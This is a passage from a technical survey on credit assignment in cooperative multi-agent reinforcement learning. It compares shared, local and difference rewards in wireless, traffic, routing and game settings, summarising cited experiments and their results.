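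The researchers compared several learning methods with a fixed rule, called sense-and-avoid, that always took the widest gap in the latest snapshot of the band. A single radar using this rule earned the highest reward in all five test environments, but three radars using it together did very badly. In one environment, each of the three claimed about 61 megahertz on average, too much for all of them to fit into 100 megahertz without overlapping. The average colliding bandwidth per radar rose from 0.2 megahertz with one radar to 40.7 with three.

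Three radars that used the researchers' own learning method, which also adjusts its learning settings as it trains, averaged only 2.0 megahertz of collisions in the same environment. They avoided collisions largely by using little bandwidth. Each settled near 10 megahertz, the narrowest slice the experiment allowed, so the three together used less than a third of the band. This is a sensible policy with a collision weight of 30.3, but a designer who valued bandwidth more would need a different weight. Among groups of identical agents, the method had the best average reward in four of the five environments.

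Four of the five environments replayed signals the researchers had recorded over the air in two university buildings. Liang, Lu, Lee, Baziza Paz and their colleagues used only simulated signals in their experiments. Even with recordings, the learning radars existed only in software, and a recorded transmitter cannot react when a radar interferes with it. Elliott and colleagues call their results an intermediate step towards live tests.

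### Seven base stations with one reward

Sharing a reward becomes harder as the number of choices grows. In *FedCritic*, Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci (2026) simulated seven base stations that could all transmit on the same 32 narrow frequency channels, called subcarriers. Each station served eight phones. On each subcarrier, a station could stay silent or transmit to one phone at one of five power levels, giving 1 + 8 × 5 = 41 options.

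All seven stations received the same team reward in every time slot. The reward was the sum of the data rates in all cells, with extra weight for phones that had fallen behind a minimum rate, minus a penalty for power that leaked into neighboring cells. Each station therefore had a reason to leave some subcarriers to its neighbors.

The stations trained with a central critic did not learn to do this. They kept transmitting on nearly all subcarriers at once, so neighbors collided almost as often as possible. Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci then gave each station its own critic, which received only local measurements and summaries of its neighbors' activity. After every update, each station averaged its critic's parameters with those of its neighbors. These stations divided up the subcarriers, collided far less and reached a higher total rate. Averaging the policies instead of the critics also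 reduced collisions, but gave a lower total rate.

A correct incentive, then, does not ensure that agents will act on it. A station that silences one subcarrier directly changes only one of the 7 × 32 = 224 station-and-subcarrier pairs in the total. The benefit to its neighbors can easily be masked by the changes other stations make in the same slot. This masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the stations with averaged critics learned from a reward of the same kind and did better. Training was also fairly short, at 250 updates, and a central critic might catch up with more time or better tuning.

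Farajzadeh and Erol-Kantarci proved that repeated averaging makes the critics agree as long as the stations' policies stay fixed, but they offer no such proof for the full process, in which the policies change too. The method needs no central critic, but each station still needs the team reward during training, so some part of the network must add up the results of all seven cells and send the total back in every slot.

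### One poor performer affects everyone

Dahal and Vaezi (2025) raise a different objection to central rewards in *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*. They argue that when a central controller gives every agent the same reward or penalty, one agent's poor performance affects all of them.

Their alternative keeps the rewards local and shares some of the experience. They simulated two neighboring base stations with three phones each. For each phone, a station could raise or lower the power by one decibel and shift the beam by one step. A station's reward was the product of (1 + SINR) over its own phones, which rises whenever the phones' total data rate rises. If a phone's signal quality was too low, or if interference from the other cell was too strong, the reward was −100 instead.

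Each station also sent some of its experiences to the other, which added them to its own replay memory. A station sent an experience only if interference from the neighboring cell had exceeded −110 dBm, roughly the receiver's own noise level. Weaker interference hardly matters, so the neighbor would learn little from the experience. The stations sent nothing about 75% of the time, yet they achieved 98% of the spectral efficiency (data rate per unit of bandwidth) of stations that shared every experience. Their performance also came close to that of a centrally trained system based on the method of Lu and colleagues.

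Stations that learned locally from a central reward did worse, which Dahal and Vaezi attribute to the effect of one poor performer on the rest. That effect is partly intended, because if station A raises its power and ruins reception in cell B, a lower reward should teach A to stop. But if a phone in cell B loses its signal because its user has walked behind a building, A receives the same lower reward even though its action did no harm.

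The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from this effect. The stations with selective sharing had local rewards and also learned from each other's experience, while those with the central reward had neither. Stations with local rewards but no shared experience also did worse than those with selective sharing. The gain may come more from shared experience than from the absence of a central reward.

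## Why a shared reward tells each agent too little

A base station with a shared reward can eventually distinguish the losses it causes from chance losses elsewhere, because the chance losses average out over many trials while the effect of its own choice remains. But this takes more trials as the team grows.

### How many trials an agent needs

Suppose the shared reward G is the sum of N independent contributions, one from each agent, and each contribution varies randomly from trial to trial with variance s². One agent compares two actions, and the better one adds d to its contribution. Because the variances of independent contributions add, the other agents add noise with variance (N − 1)s² to every reward this agent receives.

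If the agent tries each action n times and compares the two average rewards, the difference between the averages has a noise variance of 2(N − 1)s²/n. For a reliable comparison, d should be at least z times the square root of that variance, which gives

n ≥ 2z²(N − 1)s²/d²

At z = 2, the agent ranks the two actions correctly about 98% of the time. With s = d = 1, it needs 8 trials per action to reach z = 2 in a team of 2, and 800 in a team of 101. An agent rewarded only for its own contribution would need about 8 in a team of any size. Halving d, the better action's advantage, quadruples the number of trials. Making G the average of the contributions instead of their sum doesn't change the number of trials, because it shrinks d and s by the same factor.

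Real contributions are rarely independent. If the contributions of every pair of other agents have correlation ρ, the noise variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 2)ρ. In the team of 101, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the number of trials needed from 800 to 8,720. Rush hour creates this kind of correlation in road traffic because it delays all drivers at once. An agent that can observe the common cause can remove much of the noise by comparing trials under similar conditions. Negative correlation also reduces the noise. When agents compete for a fixed total, for example, one agent's gain offsets another's loss.

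Learning suffers more when an agent's actions are correlated with the other agents' behavior. If a radio tests high power mainly at night, when its neighbors are silent, high power will look better than it is, and more trials on the same schedule will not correct the error.

Even without noise, one shared number gives each agent little information. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) analyzes a one-step problem in which each of n agents has a right action worth 1 and a wrong action worth 0. The shared reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. If each agent saw its own reward, a single trial would show every agent its right action. The shared reward can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different reward sequences, and a learner that sees only these rewards can end up with at most that many policies.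 There are 2ⁿ possible sets of right actions, so with few trials, most of these sets have no good match among the policies the learner can reach.

Bagnell and Ng used this count to prove that, in the worst case, any such learner needs at least about 0.32n/ln(n + 1) trials to come within 5% of the best result. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, that is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years.

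They also proved that the number of trials needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of agents if the learner sees every agent's own reward and knows which agents directly affect which. The chance of a bad estimate for any one agent falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials are enough for many more agents. The proof assumes that each agent has a limited number of neighbors and that exploration covers every local situation. The designer must then use the estimates to find a policy for the whole system, which can take a lot of computation.

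### Policy gradients in large teams

Many current methods adjust the policy directly instead of comparing action values. In a policy-gradient method, the policy has adjustable parameters. After each action, the agent shifts them in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. With a shared reward, that return contains everyone's results. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the approximate variance of one agent's estimated shift:

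variance ≈ (own exploration) + (N − 1) × (noise from each other agent)

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that the other agents add at most (N − 1)(εB)²/(1 − γ²) to the variance, which has the same form as the result for two actions. Here ε is the most that any agent's choice can change the expected return, compared with its average choice, and B limits how sharply an agent's action probabilities respond to its parameters. The bound allows the added variance to grow in proportion to the number of other agents, but doesn't show that it always does.

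Yang and Liu measured how the variance grows with the number of agents in a one-step game where each of N agents sends one unit of demand to one of N resources, and all share the penalty for congestion. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, an increase of about 640 times for a team 300 times as large.

The extra variance need not grow with the number of agents, N, if a central critic knows the exact value of every joint action. Each agent can then subtract the average value over its own possible actions, holding the others' actions fixed. Kuba and colleagues proved that this subtraction removes N from the upper bound on the extra variance. Yang and Liu write that methods of this kind still carry noise that grows with the team. The noise probably remains because a real critic is a neural network that must itself learn from the noisy shared returns.

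Yang and Liu's own remedy uses outside knowledge. For many engineered systems, a mathematical model can identify an efficient state, such as balanced loads across servers. Their method calculates whether each agent's action moves the system toward that state and incorporates the result into the policy gradient. In the congestion game, the variance of this extra signal leveled off at about 2.

They then simulated agents that assign computing jobs to servers. With 2 agents, their method performed about as well as two standard policy-gradient methods. With 10, it scored −9.7, while both of the others scored about −29 despite training two and a half times as long. Some of this advantage may come from the model's information about servers, which the other methods lacked. They also used the method to train teams of up to 1,500 agents, but from 100 agents upward the model's signal had a weight of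 90%, so the agents depended heavily on that signal pointing in the right direction.

### How an agent becomes lazy

A shared reward can also leave one agent doing most of the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named this the "lazy agent" problem in deep multi-agent learning. When one agent learns something useful before its partner does, the partner's experiments can hinder the first agent and lower the team's reward, so the partner learns to stop experimenting. Their example, which they credit to Matthew Hausknecht's 2016 doctoral thesis, is a two-player soccer team rewarded for its goals. The weaker player's shots score less often, so it learns not to shoot.

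Suppose one agent working alone earns the team 10 points per episode. Adding an untrained helper cuts this to 7, although a trained one would raise it to 16. Because the team scores higher when the untrained helper is idle, the helper learns to stay idle and never gets the practice it needs to raise the score to 16.

This kind of laziness comes from a failure to learn, not a lack of incentive. A person who shirks saves effort, but these agents usually save nothing by staying idle, and an agent that could add d to G would raise its own reward by d. It stays idle because it has not found the useful behavior or because noise hides the gain, and it still receives the shared reward. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Shen (2023) trained simulated cars to provoke crashes by a self-driving car under test. Under a common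 reward, a car far from the crash receives as much as the car that provoked it.

Sunehag and colleagues found lazy agents in small grid worlds where two agents shared one reward. When a single learner chose the actions for both, it settled on inefficient policies in which only one agent was active. The problem also appeared when each agent had its own network and the two had to fetch items through a single corridor. The best plan there is to alternate, with one agent reaching the pickup point as the other returns to base. Agents that shared a network and received a label for their role learned this task perfectly. Sharing a network lets each agent use what the other learns.

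Researchers have measured laziness in several ways. The simplest is to count each agent's work. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) recorded how far each agent in a simulated warehouse traveled and how many boxes it delivered. In one successful episode, an agent trained with a standard independent method carried almost no boxes. Such an agent would also be of little use on another team.

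*Beyond Task Performance* (2026) summarizes these counts with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents handle equal amounts. If four agents deliver 10, 10, 10 and 0 boxes, the coefficient is 0.25. But unequal output can be the right division of labor. In another game by Sunehag and colleagues, one agent earns the team 10 points per apple and the other earns 1. The second agent should clear obstacles and leave the apples alone, so a count of apples would make it look lazy.

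A more direct test, which *Beyond Task Performance* also uses, is to remove an agent and measure how far the team's performance drops. The drop is negative if the team does better without the agent. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the remaining agents may have taken over the removed agent's work. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) estimates each agent's contribution with an adapted difference reward, which compares the team's result with what it would have been without that contribution. The computation required grows only in proportion to the team's size, and the estimates correlated strongly with the agents' true individual rewards where these were available.

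*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) instead defines an agent as fully lazy if its actions have no causal effect on the environment outside the agents. Giving agents an extra reward for having such an effect improved results in combat and soccer games where the team reward was rare. But an effect can be harmful, so this measure detects whether an agent is active but not whether it helps the team.

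### Own and shared rewards compared

Rewarding agents for their own results removes much of the noise but brings back the conflict of interest. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, tested both kinds of reward, and mixtures of the two, on routers that split internet traffic among several paths. The system objective was to minimize the load on the busiest link, and the shared reward was 1 minus that load. One individual reward was based only on the links attached to the router, and another on every link its traffic could reach. In some mixtures, the weight of the individual reward faded during training, so the agents ended up learning mainly from the system objective.

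They ran each version ten times on each of three networks. Added together, the runs that converged were:

| Reward | Converged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Shared | 7 |
| Own, attached links | 12 |
| Own, reachable links | 12 |
| Shared plus own, attached links | 16 |
| Shared plus own, reachable links | 20 |
| Shared plus fading own, attached links | 20 |
| Shared plus fading own, reachable links | 23 |

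Chance could easily explain the gap between 7 and 12, but hardly the gap between 7 and 23. The shared reward depends on a single link, so it gives a router that doesn't affect that link's load no information about its own choice. The own reward for attached links leaves out distant ones. In most of the failed runs with this reward that Mao and colleagues examined on the simplest network, the most or least loaded link wasn't attached to any learning router. The fading mixtures did best but needed careful tuning, and the researchers call the experiments preliminary.

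Bagnell and Ng also found that agents learned faster from their own rewards than from a shared one in a simulated ring of computers, where a failed machine makes its neighbors more likely to fail. They warn that agents trained on their own rewards may not reach the best result for the whole network.

In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) compared the two rewards in six versions of a game in which agents collect food, some of it together. They used two learning methods, one in which each agent estimates values from its own observations and one with a central critic. They also designed a third reward, which gives each agent only the rewards of agents it can affect. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results.

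| Reward | Without central critic | With central critic |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Shared | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Rewards of agents it can affect | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The shared reward was clearly better than the own reward only with a central critic, perhaps because the critic could account for some of the other agents' behavior. In a second game, where agents had to spread out over several targets, the shared reward worked well in small teams but poorly in large ones. Performance fell less with own rewards as the team grew, and Le and Ta's design performed well at every size.

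### Credit over time and credit between agents

Credit assignment has an older meaning in reinforcement learning that applies to a single agent. When a reward arrives late, the agent must work out which of its earlier actions led to it. Du and colleagues call this temporal credit assignment, to distinguish it from dividing credit among the members of a team.

A team can have to work out both which steps mattered (credit over time) and which agents mattered (credit between agents). Liang and colleagues' four car-to-car links had up to 100 steps to deliver their messages, so up to 400 choices could affect the final result. Q-learning handles credit over time by gradually passing a late reward back to earlier actions. It doesn't handle credit between agents, because every agent passes back the same shared reward, whether or not it helped to earn it. Bagnell and Ng's problem with right and wrong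 actions lasts only one step, so it involves only credit between agents. In 2023, Du and colleagues described rare and delayed team rewards as relatively unexplored.

### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

Le and Ta's design uses timing to assign credit between agents. An action cannot change another agent's reward until its effects reach that agent, so any reward the other agent receives before then is noise for judging the action.

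In this method, each agent has its own reward, and the system objective is the sum of these rewards. A dependence graph records which agents can influence which others' next situation at each step. To update agent A's policy, the method follows these links forward from A's action and finds the first step at which a chain of influence reaches each other agent. Le and Ta call this step the meeting time. A's return includes all of A's rewards, plus each other agent's rewards from that agent's meeting time onward.

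Suppose A can influence B within one step, B can then influence C within another, and nothing A does reaches D. Over three steps, A's return includes these rewards:

| Rewards of | Now | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | yes |
| D | no | no | no |

This return contains 6 rewards, whereas the ordinary shared return would contain all 12. If the rewards vary independently and by the same amount, leaving out the other 6 halves the noise variance.

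Leaving out the other six does not change A's average update, because they do not depend on A's current action and their effects on A's policy cancel out over many trials. Le and Ta proved that the expected policy gradient stays exactly the same when the graph contains every real influence. Unnecessary links only add back noise. The reduction in trials depends on how sparse the graph is. When no agent affects any other, the number of team trials that guarantees a near-stationary policy grows as N², compared with N³ for the ordinary gradient. When every agent affects every other, both grow as N⁴.

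A missing link is more serious, because the agent then ignores harm or benefit it causes. Le and Ta's upper bound on the resulting error contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 380 at γ = 0.95. Small mistakes about who affects whom can therefore matter a great deal when agents plan far ahead.

Designers often do not know the graph, so Le and Ta also developed a way to learn it. One network predicts agent A's action from A's situation alone. A second network also receives agent B's situation before and after the action. If B's information reduces the uncertainty about A's action by more than 10%, the method draws a link from A to B. Because the learned graph contains errors, the method lowers the weight of rewards without a link instead of dropping them. In the food-collecting game, learned graphs worked almost as well as one based on the researchers' knowledge of the rules.

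They did not improve results in a simplified combat game based on *StarCraft*. The learning procedure detects only the effects of actions, so it can miss influence that comes from an agent's situation, such as when a robot blocks a corridor by standing in it. It also assumes that an agent's local view shows which other agents can affect it, which fails when another agent arrives from outside that view. The method also needs separate rewards. If the designer can measure only the team's total and divides it evenly, each agent again learns from an ordinary shared reward.

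On a radio channel, interference lowers other links' rates in the same time slot, so there is no delay to exploit. Le and Ta use a second graph to account for immediate effects. A sender would then learn only from the rates of receivers within its range, which could remove most of the noise in a city-wide network. In a single building where every sender reaches every receiver, the graph would not exclude any receivers.

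## Difference rewards: paying each agent for what it changes

A designer can also reduce the noise in a shared reward by subtracting the part of the total that would have been there anyway. A difference reward compares the system objective with the value it would have had if one agent had taken a fixed default action, such as staying silent, while all the others acted as they did:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

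Here cᵢ is agent i's default, and a₋ᵢ again stands for the others' actions.

Suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ and the others keep their actions. The subtracted term contains the default in place of agent i's action, so it stays the same and cancels:

Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = [G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]

= G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

An agent therefore raises its difference reward exactly when it raises G, and by the same amount. The shared reward has the same property, so the two rewards have the same equilibria.

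For the two links on one channel, with silence as the default, a silent link always gets 0 because its action and its default are the same. A link that transmits alone gets 3.46 − 0 = 3.46. When both transmit, the total is 1.87, but it would have been 3.46 if either link had stayed silent, so each gets 1.87 − 3.46 = −1.59.

| | Link 2 off | Link 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| **Link 1 off** | 0, 0 | 0, 3.46 |
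| **Link 1 on** | 3.46, 0 | −1.59, −1.59 |

In a large system, most of the other agents' results appear in both terms and cancel. If a city has 1,000 links and link 1's signal reaches only ten receivers, the other 990 rates are the same with and without link 1, so they drop out of link 1's reward. In the team of 101 agents with independent contributions, an agent needs 800 trials per action with the shared reward, but only 8 with a difference reward whose default contributes nothing.

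### Factored and learnable rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the theory of difference rewards at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), they want an agent's reward to be factored and to have high learnability. A reward is factored if it moves in the same direction as G whenever that agent alone changes its action. Learnability measures how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own action compared with everyone else's. A shared reward is always factored, but its learnability is poor in a large team. An own reward usually has high learnability but is not factored.

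Agents that pursue their own rewards can lower G even when those rewards add up to G. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate this with rush-hour traffic. If G is the sum of how well all the drivers do, the drivers' own rewards add up to it exactly, but each driver who pursues their own reward slows down the rest. G rises if every driver gains, but it falls if one driver gains less than the others lose in total.

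They proved that a system is factored exactly when each agent's reward increases with G for any given state of the things the agent cannot affect. Subtracting from G any quantity the agent cannot affect meets this condition, so the designer has many rewards to choose from. In general, though, no reward can be both factored and perfectly learnable. Suppose one agent chooses a number x, another chooses y, and G = xy. A reward that depends only on x contains no noise from the other agent. But a larger x raises G when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so no such reward can increase with G in both cases. With 0 as the default, the first agent's difference reward is xy − 0 = xy, which is G itself, so the subtraction removes no noise.

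Wolpert and Tumer called their version the Wonderful Life utility, after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

### The El Farol bar

An early test of difference rewards used a variant of the El Farol bar problem. In the original problem, as Challet and Marsili describe it in *Shedding light on El Farol*, 100 customers independently decide whether to go to a bar with 60 seats, and nobody enjoys it when it is crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated a harder version in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to G, which peaks at 2.21 with six visitors and approaches zero as the crowd grows.

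Six visitors on each of the seven nights would account for only 42 of the 168 agents. The best arrangement therefore puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, for a total reward of about 13.2. If the agents spread out evenly, every night has 24 visitors and the total reward is about 3.1.

Wolpert and colleagues gave the agents one of three rewards: an equal share of the value of the night they attended, the whole week's G, or a difference reward with staying home as the default. The difference reward is the night's value minus what it would have been with one fewer visitor.

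With equal shares, an agent on the sacrificed night gets almost nothing and would get 0.31 by joining a night with six visitors. So it moves, and so do the others, until every night is overcrowded. With the difference reward, the agent would get −0.03 for joining such a night, because a seventh visitor lowers the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. It gets about 0 where it is, so it stays.

The agents used the same simple learning rule and settings with each reward. The convergence times below come from averages over 50 runs, and the last column comes from one typical run in which all nights counted. The researchers also ran a version in which only one night counted towards G.

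| Reward | Weeks to converge, all nights count | Weeks to converge, one night counts | G after 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | Got worse over time | Got worse over time | 3.25 |
| Shared (G) | 6,500 | 1,250 | 6.01 |
| Difference | Under 220 | About 250 | 13.05 |

Since only the reward differed, this is good evidence that the subtraction speeds up learning. It also fits Wolpert and Tumer's calculation that, with the agents spread evenly over the week, the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as G. The difference reward also requires less information, because each agent needs only the attendance on its own night, whereas G requires the attendance on all seven.

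The bar is a favorable case because the agents affect one another only through their rewards. Wolpert and Tumer also report a simulation of internet routing, in which one router's choices can delay another's traffic. They built approximate difference rewards by guessing which effects of each router's choices mattered most. Routers using these rewards carried more traffic than idealized routers that were always given the shortest path, and they avoided the Braess paradox present in some of the networks.

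### Choosing the default

The alignment proof works for any default, but a poor choice of default can make an agent's reward noisier than G. Suppose link 2 transmits at random in half of trials while link 1 compares transmitting with silence. Transmitting is better by 0.93 on average with every reward in this table, but the variances differ.

| Reward for link 1 | Variance when on | Variance when off | Sum |
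|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (G) | 0.63 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| G minus its value with link 1 silent | 6.38 | 0 | 6.38 |
| G minus its average over link 1's two actions | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.19 |

The number of trials needed is proportional to the last column. With silence as the default, link 1 needs about 76% more trials than with the shared reward, because its reward for transmitting varies from 3.46 to −1.59 and there is hardly any outside noise for the subtraction to remove. The comparison changes in a larger system. Adding ten links out of range, each with a rate whose variance is 1, would raise the sum for the shared reward from 3.63 to 23.63 and leave the other two sums unchanged.

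The reward in the bottom row, which Tumer and Wolpert named the Aristocrat utility, subtracts an average instead of a single default. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, they write that, under mild approximations, it is the most learnable of all rewards that subtract from G something the agent cannot affect. They tested it on a set of measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the aim was to bring the average error of the chosen devices as close to zero as possible. Agents that received G struggled to learn, while those with the Aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, they beat a simple random search by a factor of up to 20. They were also the only agents to make good use of the extra devices in larger sets.

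The drawback is that the designer must compute G for every action the agent could have taken. A single default is easier to compute and often good enough. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had agents pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, with one agent choosing the bin for each item. After 200 steps, agents with a single-default reward used 3.3 bins on average, compared with 7.8 for agents with a shared reward.

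The same paper shows that "the agent is absent" is not always the best default. In a second test, 100 simulated people each chose three of four music formats, and G depended on their tastes, their friends' choices and the formats' popularity. A default of choosing no format, which resembles a standard method in economics, gave clearly worse results than a default of choosing all four. No agent could actually choose all four, but the default in a difference reward does not have to be a possible choice.

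### Charging links for their interference

On a radio channel, silence is the natural default, and the difference reward takes a form that engineers also reached by thinking about prices. Let G be the weighted total rate, where link k has weight wₖ and rate Cₖ. If link i were silent, its own rate would be 0 and every other link's rate would rise from Cₖ to some higher value Cₖ′. Then

Dᵢ = (sum of wₖCₖ over all links) − (sum of wₖCₖ′ over all links except i)

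= wᵢCᵢ − (sum of wₖ(Cₖ′ − Cₖ) over all links except i)

The last line is the link's own rate minus the loss it causes to the other links. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Power Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Nasir and Guo, 2018) uses this expression as each transmitter's reward. Nasir and Guo call each loss a price that the link pays for its interference, much as a marginal-cost road toll charges drivers for the delay their cars cause.

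The rate a receiver loses to interference from transmitter i is easy to compute because the rate formula is known. The receiver measures the total interference and how much of it comes from transmitter i. A central trainer subtracts that part and applies the formula again to get the rate without transmitter i, so nobody has to switch the transmitter off.

The reward matches a difference reward exactly only if the penalty covers every link that suffers. Nasir and Guo counted a receiver only when the transmitter's signal reached it with more than five times the noise power. This threshold matters little in a dense network, but on a quiet channel it can leave out most of the harm. Suppose a receiver's own signal is 100 times the noise, and a transmitter adds interference of five times the noise, just at the threshold. If there was no interference before, the receiver's rate falls from 6.66 to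 4.14, and the transmitter is not penalized for the loss. If there was already interference of 50 times the noise, the rate falls by only 0.09.

Nasir and Guo simulated wireless networks of 19 to 100 links, with one transmitter at the center of each cell. Every 20 milliseconds, each transmitter chose one of ten power levels from zero to the maximum, using its own measurements and slightly outdated reports from up to five neighbors it interfered with and up to five that interfered with it. All the transmitters used copies of one neural network, which the trainer updated using experience from all of them. Training lasted 40,000 decisions, or about 13 minutes of simulated time.

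They compared the learned policy with two standard optimizers. The table shows average rates per link, in bits per second per hertz, for transmitters one kilometer apart.

| Method | 19 links | 50 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same network | 2.78 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| Trained on a different 19-link network | 2.50 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Better optimizer, complete current measurements | 2.66 | 2.17 | 1.90 |
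| Other optimizer, measurements one step old | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Full power everywhere | 1.37 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

The learned policy could beat an optimizer with better information because these optimizers find good settings but not always the best ones. Its lead shrank from about 5% to 1% as the network grew to 100 links, which Nasir and Guo attribute to the limit of five neighbors. With the learned policy, a transmitter chose its power in under half a millisecond regardless of network size. One of the optimizers needed about 35 milliseconds for 100 links, longer than the time between decisions.

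Nasir and Guo also trained the transmitters to share the channel more fairly by giving more weight to links with low average rates. The results were again close to the optimizers' or better in most layouts, but clearly worse when the transmitters were only 200 meters apart. Nasir and Guo did not train the same transmitters with their own rewards or a shared reward, so the experiment shows that interference prices work, but not how much of the success is due to them.

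Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Resource Management*, adopted the price and summed it over all other cells, with no threshold. Their access points recharge users' devices by radio before collecting data from them. In simulations, the total rate came close to that of a centralized optimizer, and the gap narrowed as they added cells. This sum is not quite a difference reward, because a device may draw some of its energy from a neighboring cell's charging signal, and the formula gives that cell no credit for it. To include this benefit, the designer would have to recalculate how strongly each device could have transmitted without that energy.

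### When nobody can recompute G

Many systems have no formula like the one for data rates. A designer with a simulator can rerun each step with one agent's action replaced, but this takes an extra run for every agent, and many environments cannot be rewound. The designer can instead train a model to predict what would have happened.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, did this with a method called COMA. During training, a central critic learns to estimate Q(s, a), the team's expected return when the agents take the joint action a in state s. Each agent then adjusts its policy according to its advantage:

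Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)) over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′

The average weights each action by how often the agent currently takes it. The resulting advantage is the Aristocrat utility with a learned critic in place of G. Suppose link 2 is on, link 1 transmits 90% of the time, and the critic has learned the total rates correctly. The average is then 0.9 × 1.87 + 0.1 × 3.46 = 2.03. Link 1's advantage is −0.16 when it transmits and 1.43 when it stays silent, so the update makes it less likely to transmit.

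The subtracted average changes whenever the policy does, which had put earlier researchers off the Aristocrat utility. A method that learns action values would be chasing a reward that depends on its own policy. Policy gradients avoid this difficulty. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the baseline in a policy gradient can be anything that does not depend on the agent's action. If b is the baseline and π(a) the probability of action a, its expected effect on the gradient is

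sum over a of π(a) × ∇log π(a) × b = b × ∇(sum over a of π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged.

The critic also has to be practical to train. With four agents and 16 actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 65,536 outputs. Foerster and colleagues feed the other agents' actions into the network as inputs, so it needs only 16 outputs, one for each action of the agent in question. One forward pass then gives every value needed for the average.

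COMA was tested on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where each agent controls one unit and sees only as far as its weapons reach. The table gives average win rates in percent, over 35 training runs per method. The three learning methods all used a single reward shared by all agents, based on damage dealt and taken, enemies killed and battles won.

| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
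|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local critic (better of two versions) | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Central critic, same baseline for every action | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of credit assignment, because those agents differ only in what they subtract. COMA won 4 to 10 percentage points more often, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of the four battles. Moving from local critics to a central one brought larger gains in three of the four battles. In the last battle, a simple rule of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time beat all the learning methods. Foerster and colleagues found that the main obstacle to larger teams was exploration, which a better baseline does not solve.

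Later work also makes it less clear how much agents need a central critic. In *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019), agents that learned independently, partly by imitating their own past successes, won more of these battles than COMA did in its published results.

A critic that predicts returns must keep relearning, because the return from the same joint action changes as the agents' policies improve. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid this by using the reward function instead. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, uses the true reward function if the designer knows it. Otherwise, it trains a network to predict the team's immediate reward from the state and the joint action, a relationship that stays the same while the agents learn. They report that the version with the learned network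 was also effective in their experiments.

A difference reward is often a small gap between two large numbers, so small relative errors in any learned model can exceed the reward itself. Suppose the team earns about 100 and one agent's choice changes that by 1. A model accurate to within 2% can be off by 2 in each term, and so by as much as 4 in the difference. Errors that affect both terms equally cancel, but the model may have been trained on few examples of an action that agents rarely take, and its error for that action can be quite different.

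The effect of a model error depends on which term contains it. If the designer measures the actual G and uses the model only for the term with the default action, the error cannot depend on what the agent did, so it adds noise but the proof of alignment still holds. In COMA, both terms come from the critic. If the critic overestimates the value of the action an agent took, the update makes that action more likely even when the action lowers the team's return.

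### Effects that arrive later

The alignment proof also assumes that the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action. That assumption fails if the action changes what other agents do next. Wolpert and Tumer tested this case in the bar problem by giving some agents two followers each, who had to attend on the same night as their leader.

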